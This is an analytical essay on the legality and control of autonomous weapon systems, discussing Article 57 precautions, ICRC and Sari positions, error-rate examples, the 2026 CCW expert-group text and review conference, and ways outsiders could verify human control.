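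Independent information has to reach the person in a form they can use. In *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, Puscas (2022) argues that an interface gives people control only if it is usable and they are trained to use it. It must let them monitor and override the weapon. The Patriot director's mistake about the firing mode shows why the display should also make clear what the weapon will do next. Developers can add panels that explain how the software reached its conclusion, but Puscas warns that these make the operator's task more complex and can weaken control.

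Giving one person all four conditions is often impossible. After the second shootdown in 2003, the US Air Force stopped Patriot units from deciding to fire, even in self-defence, and left every decision to its own controllers, who had a wider view of the airspace and clear authority to refuse. But Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for a unit to ask permission, and he accepts that defending against a large missile attack requires a high degree of automation. Patriot units fired nothing more in that war, and by luck there were no more missiles to stop. Workload is easier to control when a force chooses its own targets, because the commander who sets the number of targets also determines how long an officer can spend on each.

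Armed forces could also measure c directly. In an exercise, instructors could mix known false targets into the list, such as a school labelled as a barracks, and count how many the reviewers reject. They would need to include plenty of correct targets and run the exercise long enough for reviewers to tire and begin to trust the system. The results would show whether a required approval was catching errors or only recording that someone was present. Hawley wants crews to train on "tough cases" of this kind.

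## Whether the legal duties can be met before a weapon is activated

An officer reviewing a proposed target can examine at least a name or a photograph, but a person who activates an AWS may have no particular target to examine because the weapon has not found one yet. Article 57 still requires that person to do everything feasible to verify the target and to assess the likely harm to civilians. Lawyers disagree about whether anyone can do this before activation and, if not, whether a machine may complete the verification and assessment.

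### Judging every possible strike in advance

The ICRC argues that people must make the legal judgments, because states and armed groups are abstract entities that can act only through people. A machine may carry out "technical tasks", but a person must determine whether an object is a military objective and whether the machine's work is good enough for the attack to be lawful.

The timing of these judgments depends on when an attack begins. If a munition circles for two hours and then destroys a radar, the attack could begin at launch or only when the munition picks out the radar. The ICRC acknowledges that opinions differ, but treats each engagement as an attack that begins at activation. One of its reasons is that people have to make the legal judgments and cannot make them after activation. That reason will not persuade anyone who doubts that people must make all of these judgments. The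 other is the precedent of the CCW's amended protocol on mines, which applies several of the rules on attacks from when someone lays a mine, not from when it explodes.

When users activate the weapon, they must therefore be satisfied that every strike it could make would be lawful, whatever triggers it, anywhere in the search area and at any time while it is active. They must also allow for any relevant change they could reasonably foresee. The ICRC considers it an indiscriminate attack to activate a weapon meant for troop carriers if users can expect civilian vehicles to trigger it, or if they do not know what else could trigger it.

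Nobody could make such a judgment about a weapon that might strike almost anything, so the ICRC wants limits that reduce the number of possible outcomes. It says the weapon should attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. A civilian lorry is a military objective only while soldiers are using it, and it may look just like one carrying fleeing civilians. The ICRC also wants users to limit the area and duration of the weapon's use and the number of strikes, and to activate it only where there are no civilians or civilian objects. As far as feasible, someone should be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off. Otherwise, it needs a reliable way to destroy or disable itself.

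With some weapons, users could not meet their legal duties whatever limits they set. The ICRC wants to prohibit weapons whose effects users cannot adequately understand, predict and explain, which it thinks would probably include those whose machine-learning software changes how they work during an attack. It also wants to prohibit AWS that target people, who may be wounded or surrender before the strike. Gestures can be ambiguous. For instance, some states regard a white flag as surrender, and others only as a request to talk. The ICRC (2026) again raised the danger to wounded and surrendering fighters in an August working paper.

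The ICRC says the law may require using a slower weapon if an autonomous weapon system acts too fast for anyone to intervene and the slower weapon would let someone prevent civilian harm.

### The four parts of verification

Sari replies that nobody can finish verifying a target before the weapon has found it. He divides verification into gathering information, assessing how reliable it is, classifying the target under the law, and confirming that this particular person or object is the one the force is about to strike.

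Before launch, an officer can establish that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives, but this does not establish whether a vehicle that a sensor detects an hour later is a launcher. It could be an ice-cream van, an example from the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), which is a shorter version of Sari's argument.

Several sources support his view that the duty concerns the individual target. Article 57 refers to "the objectives to be attacked", and the ICRC's 1958 draft rules required attackers to make sure that these were "duly identified". Norway's military manual says that planners of an attack on a person must locate "the right person". The Danish and Norwegian manuals require the attacker to keep checking a target until the attack, even if it is on an approved target list. In the Strugar case, about the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town, international judges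 asked whether credible intelligence supported treating the specific target as military, and found that none did.

These sources show that a general label cannot justify an attack on a doubtful object, but they do not settle who or what must make the final check. Sari argues that nothing in Article 57 requires people to make this check themselves, although they remain responsible for it. In his view, a machine can apply the legal presumption that a doubtful object is civilian by holding fire when a match falls below a set level of confidence. Whether that level is high enough then depends on how well people have designed and programmed the weapon.

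In his view, the duty to do everything feasible would normally require a person's involvement if that person could feasibly verify the target more reliably than the machine. But he would allow a capable machine to carry out all four parts if the military disadvantage of involving a person far outweighed the added protection.

### Harpy and SPICE-250

Sari uses two Israeli weapons to show how people and machines might divide the work. His descriptions rely largely on what the manufacturers say, and he gives no error rates for either.

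A crew can launch Harpy, a radar-hunting munition, without knowing where any radar is. Before launch, people have decided that active enemy radars are lawful targets, compiled a library of hostile air-defence systems and set the confidence required for a match. After launch, the weapon measures how well the signals it receives match the library and selects an individual radar to attack. It aborts the attack if that radar stops transmitting before impact.

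The machine does only a modest part of the work because the signal it looks for also defines the category of target. The weapon dives as soon as it confirms the match, so it does not have to track the radar for long. But a correct match does not show who is next to the radar.

The SPICE-250 is a guided bomb with a camera and software trained in advance to recognize types of target. In normal use, the pilot selects the type and assigns a particular target to each bomb. The manufacturer, Rafael, has said that the user's policy and rules of engagement determine whether a bomb that cannot find its assigned target may attack another. Rafael has also suggested that a later upgrade could let the bomb select a second target automatically.

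Sari therefore imagines a more autonomous use, in which such a weapon searches an area for mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled guns whose positions are unknown.

| Part of verification | Harpy | A weapon like SPICE-250 in Sari's imagined use |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | The weapon detects radar signals in the area | The weapon searches the area with its camera |
| Assessing reliability | People set the required confidence; the weapon measures the match | The same, but the match relies on learned visual features |
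| Classifying the target in law | People approve enemy radars as a category | People approve each category and the rules for ranking targets |
| Confirming the individual target | The weapon picks out one radar and dives | The weapon picks out vehicles, ranks them and tracks each until impact |

The second weapon is harder to defend with the same reasoning. Its software detects visual features that self-propelled guns usually have, but some construction machinery may share them. The weapon must also keep tracking the same vehicle until impact, even if another vehicle drives in front of it. If the software could alter its own target profiles during use, it would begin to change the legal category that people had approved.

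### Proportionality after activation

Attacking a radar beside a clinic can raise different questions of proportionality from attacking an identical radar in an empty field. Sari argues that nobody can weigh civilian harm against military advantage without knowing which radar the weapon will attack. The advantage can also differ between radars, since destroying the last working radar in a network may be worth more than destroying one of twenty. Sari applies the same reasoning to the duties to choose a weapon that minimises civilian harm and to prefer the target least dangerous to civilians when several are equally useful.

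The ICRC sees the same difficulty but would deal with it before launch, by making sure that no possible strike would cause excessive harm. Its one allowance is that commanders who send loitering munitions against several radars, as part of a single attack on an air-defence system, may assess the advantage of each strike in light of the whole attack. The attack must have definite limits, and unrelated strikes cannot be combined in this way.

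Sari sets out three ways to make the assessment after activation. In the first, the weapon finds a target, sends its sensor data to a person, and waits for a decision. Waiting slows the engagement, and the Lieber Institute article calls this solution operationally self-defeating. That seems right for a gun shooting down missiles but exaggerated for a munition that can circle for hours, which could often wait a minute for an answer. For such a munition, jamming is the bigger problem, and a weapon that only detects radar signals cannot send the person a useful picture.

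The second option is to let the machine assess proportionality. This avoids the delay and works without a communications link, but Sari accepts the widespread view that current systems cannot make this judgment. A program might estimate how many people are in a building, but it would still have to weigh their possible deaths against the military advantage of destroying a particular radar.

Under the third option, the weapon breaks off its attack whenever it detects a risk to civilians or their property. This is the least demanding option technically because the weapon would never need to weigh civilian harm against military advantage. But a parked car or a farm shed would often be enough to stop an attack, and an enemy who learned this could park cars beside its radars. The option also doesn't prevent misidentification, since a weapon that mistakes an ice-cream van for a launcher may detect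 nothing civilian nearby and attack the van.

### Whether the ICRC's view rules out every AWS

Sari's most serious objection is that the ICRC's reasoning, applied consistently, would make every AWS unlawful. If people must make every legal determination, and nobody can confirm the individual target until after activation, nobody could ever complete verification. Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti have argued that AWS are unlawful because automated systems cannot exercise the discretion that the law requires. The ICRC, by contrast, would prohibit only some AWS and restrict the rest.

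A judgment about everything in an area may cover each thing in it, which the charge does not take into account. A commander might launch a weapon into a stretch of sea where only two enemy frigates could trigger it. If both are lawful targets and will remain so for the next hour, the commander does not need to know which one the weapon will hit. Sari would reply that someone or something must still classify the actual ship. But he also accepts that Article 57 requires every feasible effort, not a guaranteed result. A commander who has surveyed the area, set tight limits and had no feasible way of checking again may have done what the article requires.

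The Lieber Institute article also accuses the ICRC of contradicting itself, noting that the ICRC's paper rejects classifying objects as military objectives in advance because attackers must keep checking what a target is. But the paper makes an exception, "to some extent", for objects that are military by nature, and those are the only objects the ICRC would let an AWS attack. The contradiction is therefore much smaller than the article suggests.

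Another of Sari's objections is harder to answer. The ICRC says attackers must keep collecting and analysing information during an attack as far as feasible, but if nobody can supervise the weapon, only the machine can do this. The ICRC could call the machine's part a technical task, in which sensors find an example of something a person has already judged lawful. This is close to how Sari himself describes Harpy, and he and the ICRC would probably agree about a radar-hunting munition in an empty desert.

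Sari might allow a weapon that could reliably tell rocket launchers from lorries in a busy district, if it performed well enough and the military benefit justified the risk. The ICRC would prohibit its use there because civilians are present.

So the ICRC's view does not rule out every AWS. Its demand that "any and all possible strikes" be lawful would do so if it meant that the weapon could never make a mistake, but elsewhere in the paper the ICRC asks only that users be "reasonably satisfied" and able to predict the effects with reasonable certainty. It does not say how large a risk of error this standard allows.

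### Lawful attacks without a human judgment

A third group of lawyers thinks the amount of human control is the wrong subject for the debate. Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, argues that the debate should be about whether a weapon can select and attack targets in compliance with the law. He reads Article 57 as requiring an analysis, but not requiring a person to perform it. He thinks autonomous systems may one day do this analysis as well as people, or better. He quotes another lawyer, Masahiro Kurosaki, who thinks the law focuses on people because of its history and that this focus could change.

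Jensen also relies on disagreement among states. He says the parties to the CCW have not acknowledged that the law requires human involvement in selecting and engaging targets, and that their views differ too widely to establish a prohibition. The ICRC, however, quotes the GGE's 2019 statement that human judgment is "essential" to ensure that the use of AWS complies with the law. Both can be right, because the statement does not specify what people must judge or when. A designer, a commander and an operator could all supply judgment without anyone approving the individual target.

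Disagreement among states is good evidence that they have not agreed on a new rule, but weaker evidence about the meaning of Article 57, which most of them accepted long before anyone discussed AWS at the CCW. Its phrase "those who plan or decide upon an attack" fits people more naturally than machines, although, as Sari argues, it does not prevent them from using machines to carry out the work.

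Jensen's approach has the merit of not rejecting a reliable weapon merely because it is autonomous. Jensen would also condemn a careless attack even if a person had approved it. But whoever launches the weapon has to decide before knowing the result, and so needs good reasons to expect it to comply with the law, as under Roorda's test. In practice, a commander has to make much the same prediction under Jensen's approach as under the ICRC's, but Jensen, unlike the ICRC, would accept a capable machine making further legal judgments after launch.

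### Two hundred civilian vehicles

An invented example shows how hard that prediction can be. Suppose a munition searches a district for mobile rocket launchers. During the mission, its sensors examine 200 civilian vehicles, and each has a 0.5 per cent chance of matching the launcher profile by mistake. The expected number of wrong matches is:

200 × 0.005 = 1

This does not mean that every mission will produce exactly one. If the matches are independent, each vehicle has a 99.5 per cent chance of escaping a wrong match, and the chance that all 200 escape is 0.995 multiplied by itself 200 times, or about 37 per cent. The chance of at least one wrong match is therefore:

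1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent

A weapon that correctly classifies 99.5 per cent of civilian vehicles would thus select a civilian vehicle on most such missions. A user who knew these figures could hardly claim that these errors were unforeseeable.

Suppose 40 of the vehicles are in the district at launch and another 40 arrive in each of the next four hours. The user can shorten the mission, reduce the area or do both.

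| Search | Civilian vehicles examined | Expected wrong matches | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole district, four hours | 200 | 1.0 | 63% |
| Whole district, one hour | 80 | 0.4 | 33% |
| Quarter of the district, four hours | 50 | 0.25 | 22% |
| Quarter of the district, one hour | 20 | 0.1 | 10% |

The figures for the smaller area assume that traffic falls in proportion to the area, but the remaining quarter may still have most of the vehicles if it contains the main road. To keep the chance of a wrong match below 1 per cent, the weapon can examine no more than two civilian vehicles. This supports the ICRC's preference for using AWS only where civilians are absent.

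A human check could help as much as a smaller area. If a person saw a clear picture of every match and rejected four out of five of the wrong ones, the chance of at least one wrong strike on the original mission would fall from 63 to 18 per cent.

The number of real launchers also matters. Suppose there are two in the district and the weapon has a 90 per cent chance of recognising each. Over many four-hour missions across the whole district, it would average 1.8 correct matches for each wrong one, so about 64 per cent of its matches would be correct. According to Sari, Norway's manual requires that a target be more likely than not to be lawful, while France's and Spain's require reasonable certainty. The weapon would meet the first standard but probably not the second. If the launchers had left before it arrived, every match would be wrong. Recent intelligence that launchers are present can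 therefore matter as much as the weapon's accuracy.

Some wrong matches would not lead to a strike, because a munition with one warhead can attack only once and may find a real launcher first. But a swarm could act on many wrong matches during the same mission, so a limit on the number of strikes matters as well as limits on area and time.

The 63 per cent figure is also correct only if a mistake about one vehicle does not make a mistake about another more likely, but mistakes often share a cause. Suppose the software makes no mistakes in normal light, but on one mission in ten a low sun raises the chance of a wrong match to 5 per cent for every vehicle. The average is still 0.5 per cent per vehicle, and the expected number of wrong matches per mission is still one. But the chance of at least one wrong match on a mission falls from 63 to about 10 per cent, because all the wrong matches occur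 on the one mission in ten with a low sun, which has about ten of them.

If a weapon made more errors when the sun was low, an average error rate would not show this to a commander. Separate test results for different kinds of light, terrain and vehicle might, and the commander could then keep the weapon on the ground at those times.

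## What a treaty can specify and check

A treaty could require commanders to know how often their weapon makes mistakes when the sun is low. But each detail like this gives governments one more thing to reject. Because the CCW works by consensus, any of its 128 member states can block a text. A short rule is easier to agree on but harder to test. If a treaty requires only "appropriate" control, a government accused of a breach can reply that its control was appropriate.

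The GGE worked on this problem for three years. Its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, revised a draft called the "rolling text" as the talks went on. According to Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026), the group reached consensus on the night of 4 September 2026.

### Where the drafts put control

The June 2026 draft covered weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention by an operator. As Sari explains in his Lieber Institute article, a weapon was covered under paragraph 1A if people only chose a set of possible targets or described their characteristics, but not if they determined the specific target. A munition that an officer sends to look for rocket launchers would therefore count as an autonomous weapon, but a missile that a pilot assigns to one particular launcher would not.

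Three other provisions dealt with control. Paragraph 12 required human judgment and control at a level appropriate to the operation and the weapon. Paragraph 12A required a responsible chain of command, "including ensuring assessment of legal obligations by a human". Paragraph 15C required the weapon's critical functions to be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable.

Under the December version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), states should limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of engagements. They should also make sure that software cannot significantly change the mission by itself, and that someone can switch the weapon off in time or it can disable itself. None of these provisions requires a person at the final engagement step. Apart from the off switch, people would apply these controls before or at activation. Legal reviews, testing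 and training come earlier still. The draft uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which resembles the British formula, and does not use the word "meaningful".

The drafts barely cover how staff build a target list, so they would not apply if software identified a target and an ordinary fighter jet attacked it. Two lawyers, Daragh Murray and Noam Lubell, raised this gap with a House of Lords committee, according to the UK Parliament's *Artificial intelligence in weapons systems* (2023). Lubell wanted principles that cover the whole targeting cycle, but he accepted that an instrument about one category of weapons has to define that category.

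Sari says paragraph 12A could mean either that a person must answer for the legal assessment, without necessarily performing every part of it, or that a machine may never perform any of it. He defends the first reading because he thinks the second would make every autonomous weapon system unlawful. An inspector would need different evidence under each reading. Under the first, a state could begin by naming the responsible commander and producing the weapon's test results. Under the second, it would need a record of what a person had assessed before launch.

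### "Identify", and "and" or "or"

The group dropped "identify" from the draft in May 2025 and restored it in December. Varella (2025) reports in *Make It or Break It* that delegates spent part of their September session on new wording from the ICRC for the critical functions, and that they disagreed about whether a weapon must perform all the functions by itself or only some.

If the verbs are joined by "and", a government can try to exclude its weapon by pointing to one function that people performed. It might argue, for instance, that the engineers who stored a radar signature in Harpy, a radar-hunting munition, had already identified the target. Joining some of the verbs with "or" blocks that argument but brings in many ordinary guided weapons, such as a SPICE-250 bomb whose pilot has assigned it a particular target.

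| Wording | Harpy | SPICE-250 with an assigned target |
|---|---|---|
| "Select and engage" | Covered, because the weapon picks out the radar | Not covered, because the pilot selected the target |
| "Identify, select and engage" | Covered, unless a state successfully argues that people did the identifying when they stored the signatures | Not covered |
| "Identify or select, and engage" | Covered | Covered by the verbs alone, because the bomb recognises its target and steers to it; paragraph 1A then excludes it |

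Paragraph 1A determines most of the results in this table. It includes Harpy, because a library of signatures describes a class of targets, and excludes the assigned bomb. Sari therefore advised the group to keep 1A and return to "select and engage", with selection understood to include identification. That wording would be shorter and leave less room for argument.

His advice on paragraph 12 is harder to accept. He wants an agreed definition of context-appropriate control, but if the group could not produce a good one, he would leave the phrase open and let states work out the details. A bad definition could mislead them, but without one, states would be filling in the details of a rule meant to limit their own conduct. Agreed examples might help without making the text longer. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, reports that during the final session its research institute ran four workshops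 in which delegates applied the law to realistic uses of these weapons. Governments could annex a few such cases to an instrument and state which uses they consider acceptable.

### The text of September 2026

The agreed text did not follow Sari's advice on the verbs. As quoted in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026), it covers systems "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" without intervention by a person operating them, if the engagement "results in loss of life". The loss-of-life condition is new, since the December draft had said only that a weapon was not exempt just because someone could use it without killing.

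According to a United Nations transcript, the chair stated for the record, before the group adopted the report, that he understood the test in this paragraph to be what a system can do. Delegations had proposed tests based on the purpose of a system's design or its primary function, but the group had not adopted them. A manufacturer therefore cannot exclude a weapon by advertising it for use against equipment only. Phalanx probably meets this test, since it can fire at crewed aircraft as well as missiles.

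The chair also explained that a "specific group of targets" is a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. If they specify only a class of targets and the weapon finds the members, the weapon is still an AWS. The US directive makes almost the same distinction.

Suppose a commander orders a strike on the six tanks that a drone crew has just watched drive into a wood. The munitions select which tank each will hit, but the commander has chosen the group. If the order is instead to strike any tanks in the wood, the munitions are acting as autonomous weapons, although their software and flight may be identical. An outsider would have to read the order, and perhaps the intelligence behind it, to tell which case applied. A test based on capability is poorly suited to drawing this distinction, because the munitions can do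 the same things in both cases.

Other parts of the text became weaker on the way to consensus. The December draft asked states not to manufacture, acquire, stockpile or transfer weapons that they could not use lawfully, apart from a few for training and countermeasures. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the 3 September meeting, the chair explains why he removed that paragraph. Some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might have weakened duties that states already had. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion. The deletion also removed a restriction that outsiders could have monitored, because factories and exports are easier to see than the settings of a weapon in flight.

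Two limits the ICRC wanted would have been fairly easy to specify. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asked the group to prohibit autonomous weapon systems that people trigger by their presence or that have a target profile representing a person. It also asked the group to restore an earlier restriction of targets to military objectives by nature. The chair mentioned neither proposal when he listed the changes in the revised draft, and after the November conference the ICRC was still calling for a ban on targeting people.

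An investigator could test both limits to some extent by looking at what a weapon struck. If it struck a bus, which is not military by nature, a state that claimed to have used an AWS would have to explain the strike. But the investigator would need the target profile to find out whether the operator had permitted buses as targets or the weapon had mistaken this one for a troop carrier. The investigator could read a profile that lists radar signatures, but would have to test image-recognition software with pictures of buses, because the features it has learned are not readable.

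Türkiye accepted the report on conditions that show some governments think they have conceded little. Its delegate said that the word "must" only reflects duties a state already has, and that references to human control do not create new legal standards. Türkiye is not a party to Additional Protocol I, which contains the duty to review new weapons. The delegate also wanted it recorded that nothing in the report requires a state to share source code or training data.

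### Different definitions for different rules

A definition can let governments avoid a subject altogether. Britain's Ministry of Defence once reserved the term "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", a description that fits very few weapons. Lubell told the Lords committee that when Britain denied having autonomous weapons and the United States said it used them under supervision, the two had at times been describing the same systems. In its 2024 submission for the UN Secretary-General's report on autonomous weapons, the United States said it had not thought the GGE needed a working definition, because the law applies to every weapon. But it acknowledged that delegations were reaching different conclusions partly because they did not agree on which weapons they were discussing.

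Lundgren and Wood, in a draft dated November 2026, doubt that one definition can serve every purpose. They consider the GGE's version far too broad because many weapons built to destroy equipment can also kill. Debris from an intercepted missile, for example, may fall on a town. They propose a base definition that lawyers or engineers can extend to suit the system and the task. It covers machine-based weapons that, when they work properly, can identify, select and engage targets without human input at the time. "Machine-based" excludes trained dogs and the bats to which American researchers tried to attach incendiary bombs in the Second World War. The condition "when they work properly" means that a weapon with a broken sensor still counts.

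A treaty could use this approach by applying duties to test weapons and train crews to everything in the base definition, while prohibiting only a narrower class, such as weapons that attack people. Georgia Hinds of the ICRC had described a similar structure to the Lords committee. This structure also addresses part of the complaint about breadth, because including Phalanx in a broad category does little harm if its users can meet the rules for that category.

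If a prohibition depended on a weapon's purpose, a manufacturer could describe an attack drone as defensive. Capability is harder to misrepresent because engineers with access to the weapon can test for it. Lundgren and Wood want definitions that do not prejudge the debate, but the narrower classes would determine which weapons become illegal, and governments would dispute them much as they disputed the verbs.

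### The Seventh Review Conference

The GGE recommended that the CCW's Seventh Review Conference endorse its text and decide what the group should do next. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) had counted more than 70 states, including 66 CCW members, ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft. In October, 163 states in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee supported a resolution calling for negotiation of an instrument.

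The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records the main positions, which were clear by September, when delegates met to prepare the conference. Austria wanted negotiations on a protocol. It said that a few delegations had brought in fundamental changes at the last minute, and that another mandate merely to discuss the subject would settle nothing. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions or prohibitions and argued that such weapons could make it easier to comply with the law. It agreed that human control was important but wanted each state to decide its form. Britain and China welcomed the report and asked for a new mandate that everyone could accept, without calling for a treaty.

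The conference ran from 16 November to early on 21 November. Khaama Press, citing Reuters, reports that around 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama jointly proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument but did not get consensus.

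Instead, the GGE received a mandate for 2027 and 2028. According to the Turkish news site Anews, it will develop an instrument on how international humanitarian law applies to AWS and how states should implement it, along with other possible measures. In 2028 it is to recommend the instrument's legal form, which could be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said the possibility of a binding instrument was "still open". The UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding instrument by the end of 2026. According to a separate Anews report, the ICRC regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate binding rules at once.

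The group now has to elaborate an instrument, not just hold another round of discussion, but states that oppose a treaty can block one again in 2028. Stop Killer Robots had suggested the General Assembly as an alternative forum if the CCW could not agree. Supporters could move ahead there without unanimity and could probably adopt stricter rules. But a treaty adopted there would not bind the United States, Russia or Israel if they refused to join, and the countries that joined would still need a way to check one another's compliance.

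### Checks that states carry out on themselves

Under the drafts, nearly all checking takes place inside the state that owns the weapon. In the December version, each state reviews its own weapons, tests them and trains its own crews. It must have effective "internal mechanisms" to investigate and report incidents that may have broken the law. The draft encourages states to exchange information voluntarily about how they conduct legal reviews, with allowance for national security and commercial secrets. It does not provide for inspectors or require a state to show its records to anyone abroad.

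Self-checking can still prevent harm. A test team that reports a weapon's failures honestly may keep it out of service, and an investigator with full access to military records will learn more than a foreign inspector could. But other governments have to take the results on trust, because a state that hid a poor test result would publish the same assurance as a state that never had one.

### What an outsider could see

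Rules about the final engagement step are easy to write as numerical limits. A treaty could limit an autonomous weapon system to searching at most 20 square kilometres for at most 30 minutes, and to at most two strikes. Those limits are also settings in the weapon's software, so an inspector with access to the weapon could read them. But a crew can change settings in seconds, so an inspector who found a Patriot battery in manual mode would not know which mode its crew used the next day.

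A log of each engagement would be better evidence. It could record the limits the operator entered, when the weapon was activated, the sensor reading that produced a match, and when anyone approved or stopped the attack. A gun on a ship would still have its log after the attack. A loitering munition destroys its log when it hits something, so it would have to send the data back first, and jamming may prevent that. Investigators might then have only the launch record, which would show what the operator allowed the weapon to do but not why it selected that target.

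A state could also rewrite a log before handing it over. To guard against this, it could give a neutral body a digital fingerprint of each log on the day of the strike. The fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file, does not reveal the contents, but it no longer matches if anyone later changes the file. The neutral body could then confirm that the log was the original. It could not tell whether the original was truthful, though it might notice missing logs if satellite images showed 40 strikes and the state had registered 30.

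Even a genuine log cannot show whether an operator examined a target properly. If it recorded an approval four seconds after the match appeared on the screen, investigators would know that a person approved the strike and had very little time to examine the target. If it also included the image on the screen, they could judge whether any mistake in the match was visible.

Records from the earlier stages are better evidence of why a force chose a target, but governments guard them more closely. A target list reveals what a force intends to attack and may reveal its sources, so no government would show one to a rival before a strike. Disclosure is less dangerous after the strike, when investigators could see who had proposed the target, how old the evidence was and whether anyone had objected. But staff can write a justification after the event, and the information in a target folder may be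 wrong even if every required signature is there.

Outsiders can check some of the facts used in target development because they concern the place itself. At Minab, reporters without access to US files used satellite images to establish roughly when the fence between the school and the naval base went up. A treaty could require staff to check every fixed target against imagery less than, say, six months old. After a disputed strike, investigators could compare the date of the image in the target folder with public images. The rule would be short and specific, but it would not help with targets that are people or vehicles.

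Staffing figures could also set an upper limit on the average time spent reviewing each target. Suppose a force strikes 1,000 targets in a day and says that 50 people reviewed them that day in 12-hour shifts. Those 600 working hours would allow an average of at most 36 minutes per target. With five reviewers, the limit would be 3.6 minutes. Armed forces often announce how many targets they have hit, so an outsider would need only the number of reviewers and their hours. A single day's figures would mislead, however, if the force had reviewed most of the targets months earlier. Review time is also an incomplete measure of care, because a long review using an outdated database may be less reliable than a short one using a recent photograph.

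| Evidence | What it could show | What it leaves uncertain | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage and wreckage | What the weapon hit and often what kind of weapon it was | Whether a person approved the strike | Anyone who can reach the site; satellites for larger damage |
| Software settings | Permitted targets, area, duration and number of strikes | Settings used on other days | The owner, and inspectors whom it admits |
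| Engagement log | What the weapon matched, and whether and when a person intervened | What that person understood | The owner, and investigators if it hands over the log |
| Target list and folder | Who proposed the target, on what evidence and how old it was | Whether someone added the justification later | The owner, sometimes allies, perhaps a court years later |
| Staffing and number of targets | The most time that reviewers could have spent on each | How well they used it | Target totals are often public; staffing seldom is |
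| Review records | Doubts, rejected targets and ignored warnings | Objections that nobody wrote down | The owner, and legislators or courts with the power to demand them |
| Factories, contracts and exports | Which weapons a state makes, buys or sells | How forces use them | Partly public |

An ordinary outsider could seldom see more than the first and last rows and part of the fifth. That evidence can reveal a strike on the wrong building or sales of a prohibited weapon, but rarely whether a person made a real decision just before the strike. Wreckage may contain a camera and a radio, for example, but a video link does not prove that anyone was watching. To get most of the other evidence, outsiders would need a treaty that obliges states to keep records and open them after a serious incident. Türkiye's statement suggests how strongly some states would resist if those records included software.

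### Certification and legislation in the United States

A national legislature can demand records that a foreign government will never see. ARI wants Congress to use that power before the Pentagon signs a contract. Under its proposal, an AI system would have to meet standards for privacy, robustness, human oversight, verification and explainability. A standard document called a model card would list the tests assessors had carried out, describe the training data and state the known failures and suitable uses. ARI argues that operators cannot correct a fragile design, and that limits become much harder to impose once a programme has users and political supporters.

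The UNODA page's notice of a March 2026 SIPRI event for GGE delegates similarly points out that, during procurement, armed forces specify how people and machines will interact and carry out legal reviews. At that stage, a buyer can still insist on a better display or a complete log.

A model card would give Congress something specific to check. ARI gives the example of software trained on aerial images of Houston, which may perform badly over Germany or Russia because the landscape looks different. If the card named the places in the training data, a committee could ask why the Pentagon wanted to use the system somewhere else. To stay accurate, the card would need updating whenever engineers retrained the software.

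ARI's other proposal, a minimum of five seconds for a human decision, would be among the easiest rules to verify, because a log would show how much time passed between the match and the attack. But operators could comply by waiting five seconds without looking at the screen. The proposed waivers would also need their own records. Otherwise, commanders could use them routinely without Congress noticing.

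Both proposals concern the technology, while Deveraux's plan to certify the staff who plan attacks and share the results of investigations would cover some of the human work. None of these measures would necessarily have caught the error at Minab, since trained people reportedly approved coordinates from an old database, and a certified program can still display an outdated label. To catch such errors, Congress could require the Pentagon to report how many entries on its target lists nobody has checked in the past year.
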